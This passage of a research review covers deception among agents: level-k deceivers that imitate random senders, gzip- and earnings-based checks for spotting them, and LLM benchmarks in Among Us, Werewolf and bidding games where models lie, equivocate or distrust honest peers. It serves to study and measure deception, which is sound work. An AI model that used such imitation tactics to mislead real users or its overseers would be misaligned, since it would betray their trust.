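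Shymanski and colleagues tried this on a grid, where an adversary drops obstacles in the agent's way, and in a pursuit game, where a "minnow" has to cross an arena without being caught by a "shark". Moderate weights, about 0.8 on the grid and 0.5 in the pursuit game, gave the best combination of success and unpredictability. With a weight of 0.5, the minnow swam briefly towards the shark, drew it in with a gentle weaving movement, and slipped past. At higher weights the agents became erratic and failed more often. The formula may partly explain this, because at a weight of 0.75 a minnow that dies early still gets a positive final reward if the surrogate has predicted only 20 percent of its moves.

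Shymanski and colleagues added random noise to an ordinary minnow until its actions were as random as the trained minnow's. The surrogate still predicted the noisy minnow more easily, so randomness alone does not explain why the trained one was hard to predict.

However, none of the opponents used a surrogate's predictions. The shark, for example, always heads straight for the minnow's current position. The experiments show that an agent can become hard for a simple program to predict without losing much performance, but they do not show that being hard to predict protects it. The surrogates were shallow decision trees, which make each prediction from a short series of yes-or-no tests. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge that deeper or adaptive surrogates could change the results substantially. The surrogates also predict an agent's moves rather than its goal. A driver who zigzags towards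 the bank is hard to predict from one street to the next, but may still give away the destination.

Vurankaya, Milzman and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Exploration in Multi-armed Bandits* that an agent can also learn for a private purpose while someone watches it, though more slowly.

### Opponents who think one level deeper

The drones assume that both sides reason equally well. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, study contests in which one side reasons further than the other. An IPOMDP, or interactive partially observable Markov decision process, is a model in which an agent's uncertainty includes what other agents believe. Each agent has a level:

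| Level | How it models its opponent |
|---|---|
| −1 | It has no model of the opponent as a strategist, and only reacts |
| 0 | As a level −1 player of unknown type |
| 1 | As a level 0 player, with beliefs it can influence |
| 2 | As a level 1 player |

An agent at one level can't represent an opponent at a higher one, because it would need a model of someone modelling its own full reasoning. Alon and colleagues build this limit into their definition of deception. The deceiver must profit, the victim must believe something false and act worse because of it, and the deceiver must reason at a higher level than the victim. Like Ettinger and Jehiel's, this definition excludes dummy transmitters that the attacker expects.

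The main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers the receiver a share of 1 unit, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the unit that way, and if it refuses, both get nothing. There are three types of level −1 sender. One makes random offers, and the other two start low and raise their offers when the receiver refuses, until the deal stops being worthwhile for them.

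A level 0 receiver works out which type of sender it faces. It refuses low offers from bargaining senders to get higher ones, but accepts anything from a random sender, since refusing wouldn't change the next offer. A level 1 sender exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a bargaining sender would hardly ever make, and then cuts its offers sharply. A random sender might make any sequence of offers, so the low ones never rule that type out. In the simulations, the receiver went on believing that the sender was random, and the sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected.

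### Noticing that something is wrong

A level 0 receiver can't work out what a level 1 sender is doing, but it can notice that no sender it knows of would behave that way. After each round, the defence that Alon and colleagues propose makes two checks on every type in the receiver's model:

- **Behaviour.** The receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive sequences shrink more. If the real offers compress unusually well or badly compared with the simulated ones, they fail the check. (For types whose actions don't depend on the past, the receiver can compare how often each action occurs instead.)
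- **Earnings.** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that type by now. If its real total is unusually high or low, the type fails.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once the receiver has ruled out every type, it concludes that its opponent is not one of the types in its model.

For example, a receiver that accepts every offer from a random sender should earn about 6 over 12 rounds, and 80 percent of the time it will earn between about 4.6 and 7.4. A sender that offers 0.6 once and 0.1 from then on hands over only 1.7. It can still pretend to be random, but only if it hands over at least 4.6. The defence therefore works less by exposing deceptive senders than by making them offer more.

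When the alarm goes off, the receiver refuses every later offer. This hurts both players, but the level 1 sender can predict it by simulating the receiver, so the threat influences the sender from the start. In the simulations, senders made more varied and more generous offers, at least for a while. In one setting, the defence reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 percent.

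That ratio can fall even if the receiver is no better off. Without the defence, the receiver earned about 0.1 a round from a deceiver. Against the deceiver with more room to bargain, most settings of the defence raised the receiver's earnings and the best doubled them, though some lowered them. Against the deceiver with less room, only the loosest setting helped. Under stricter settings, that deceiver soon set off the alarm, and both sides earned very little.

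False alarms are the other drawback. If the earnings check accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles, a genuine random sender will fail any one check 60 percent of the time, and it can fail in any of 12 rounds. Alon and colleagues found that the strictest settings raised a false alarm against a random sender almost every time. The loosest did so less than half the time, but still reduced the receiver's earnings from about 0.5 a round to about 0.4. The most the receiver gained from the defence was about the same amount, so the defence is worthwhile only if deceivers are at least roughly as common as genuine random senders.

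They also simulated Aumann and Maschler's game with the hedge. A level 0 column player takes the row player's choices at face value, so a level 1 row player can mislead it and win 4. A level 2 column player anticipates this and plays Right, which earns it 2 a round for as long as the row player keeps trying to mislead it. With the hedge, the level 1 row player notices that its opponent plays Right more often than a level 0 player would. It then switches to the row with the best worst case, and both sides earn 0.

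Noticing a deception is easier than finding the best reply to it. The row player avoids a loss, but by randomising correctly it could earn 1 a round in the original game, where the opponent knows that the row player is informed.

Alon and colleagues point out that their defence relies only on observation. A receiver could also test a sender it suspects, for instance by refusing an offer to see whether the next one is higher. A sender that imitates well enough will pass both checks.

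### Asking language models what they believe

Researchers can directly read the beliefs of the simulated players described so far, but they have to ask large language models what they believe. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) introduces AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game Among Us, and tests 21 models from seven families over 8,718 games. In the game, a majority of "crewmates" do tasks around a spaceship while one or two "impostors" secretly kill them. When someone finds a body or calls an emergency, the survivors meet, discuss what they have seen, and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting every impostor. Impostors win once crewmates no longer outnumber them, or if they survive until time runs out.

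Before and after each discussion, every living player states how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. Mirakhor calculates two main scores from the answers. Detection skill is 1 minus the average squared error of a player's beliefs. Deceptive efficacy is the average fall in the crewmates' suspicion of an impostor over the discussion. If their suspicion drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the impostor scores 0.1. Six other measures include how far the discussion shifted the voting, whether players' claims about where they had been were true, and how long players survived. Mirakhor also asked the 11 models with downloadable weights whether each player was an impostor, and recorded the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no". Both methods mostly gave the same chief suspect.

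When each model played against copies of itself, crewmates won 74 percent of the games. They won more than 90 percent of games with one impostor, but 46 or 65 percent of those with two, depending on crew size. All 21 models had negative scores for deceptive efficacy, between −0.005 and −0.167. On average, crewmates suspected the impostor more after the discussion than before it, but impostors still won about a quarter of the games.

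Impostors can do this because they don't have to fool anyone to win. They can kill quickly while nobody is looking, or stay out of the way until time runs out. Mirakhor then paired different models and checked whether those that won more as impostors were also better deceivers. The table gives correlations across 20 models for three common ways of turning wins into ratings:

| Rating method | Crewmate rating and detection skill | Impostor rating and deceptive efficacy | Impostor rating and survival score |
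|---|---|---|---|
| Based on win rate | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| TrueSkill | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

The survival score also counts kills. Wins are therefore some evidence of how well a model detects impostors but little evidence of how well it deceives. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one. But Mirakhor's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because a rating based only on who won can't show whether an impostor won by lying persuasively or by killing quickly.

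The negative scores are weaker evidence that the models deceive badly. As in path planning, a deceiver can't lower an accurate observer's average belief in the truth, and informative evidence raises it. In the two-target example, the attacker's average belief in the true state rose from 0.5 to 0.58 after the listening post's report. So even a perfect impostor would score zero on average against crewmates with accurate beliefs. The benchmark's crewmates were nearly that accurate, since their stated beliefs after discussions, pooled across all models, were within 0.02 of the actual frequencies.

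A skilled liar can therefore have a negative score. If the other players' testimony would have raised suspicion by 0.3 and the impostor's alibi limits the rise to 0.05, the lie has worked well, but the score is −0.05. Measuring the lie's effect would require knowing what the crewmates would have believed without it. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) comes closer by measuring opinions of both the accuser and the accused before and after each accusation in Werewolf, a game in which hidden werewolves play against villagers.

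AmongUs-X also intervenes in the conversation. It gives impostors an alibi and a choice of three types of lie, because without these models often confessed or contradicted themselves. It rejects statements that break certain rules, checks claims about location against its own records, and can warn listeners that it has detected a lie. The models therefore earned their scores with a good deal of help on both sides, and human crewmates would not get such warnings.

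Larger open models were better at detection, but not at deception. This agrees with *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), which found that impostors in 1,100 games of Among Us mostly equivocated instead of lying outright. They equivocated more under social pressure, but it rarely helped them win. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), models deceived a lot without encouragement. Explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5's messages even more deceptive, but its win rate stayed below 12 percent.

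### Talking, and trusting too little

Discussion gives deceivers a chance to lie, but it also lets the other players compare what they know. *SocialGym* (2026) tested which effect is larger by removing discussion from several games, and found that on balance discussion helped the players who were trying to find the liars. Without it, the werewolves' win rate rose from 56 to 73 percent, and in Resistance, where hidden spies sabotage missions, the spies' win rate rose from 59 to 70 percent. Letting the villagers reason privately before they voted made little difference, so most of the benefit came from hearing what others said.

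LLM agents also do better if they keep track of what they have learned. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) compared 200 pairs of games that differed only in whether the agents received an explicit summary of beliefs about who was on which side. With the summary, the good side's win rate rose from 20.5 to 39 percent.

But an observer can also be too suspicious. The receiver in Alon and colleagues' model, for example, distrusted senders that really were random. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested for excessive suspicion in recent language models. One agent in a group of four knows which room is deadly, and may warn the others or mislead them. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, about half of the 237 uninformed agents expressed doubt about its warnings. The share expressing doubt was 84 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 65 percent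 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the agents who expressed doubt, 44 percent entered the deadly room, compared with 21 percent of those who did not.

Doubt may not have caused all of this difference, since the sceptical agents may have differed in other ways. Having already been assigned to the deadly room by the group's plan does not seem to explain why agents doubted the warning, since this was true of only 15 agents, and they were less sceptical than the rest.
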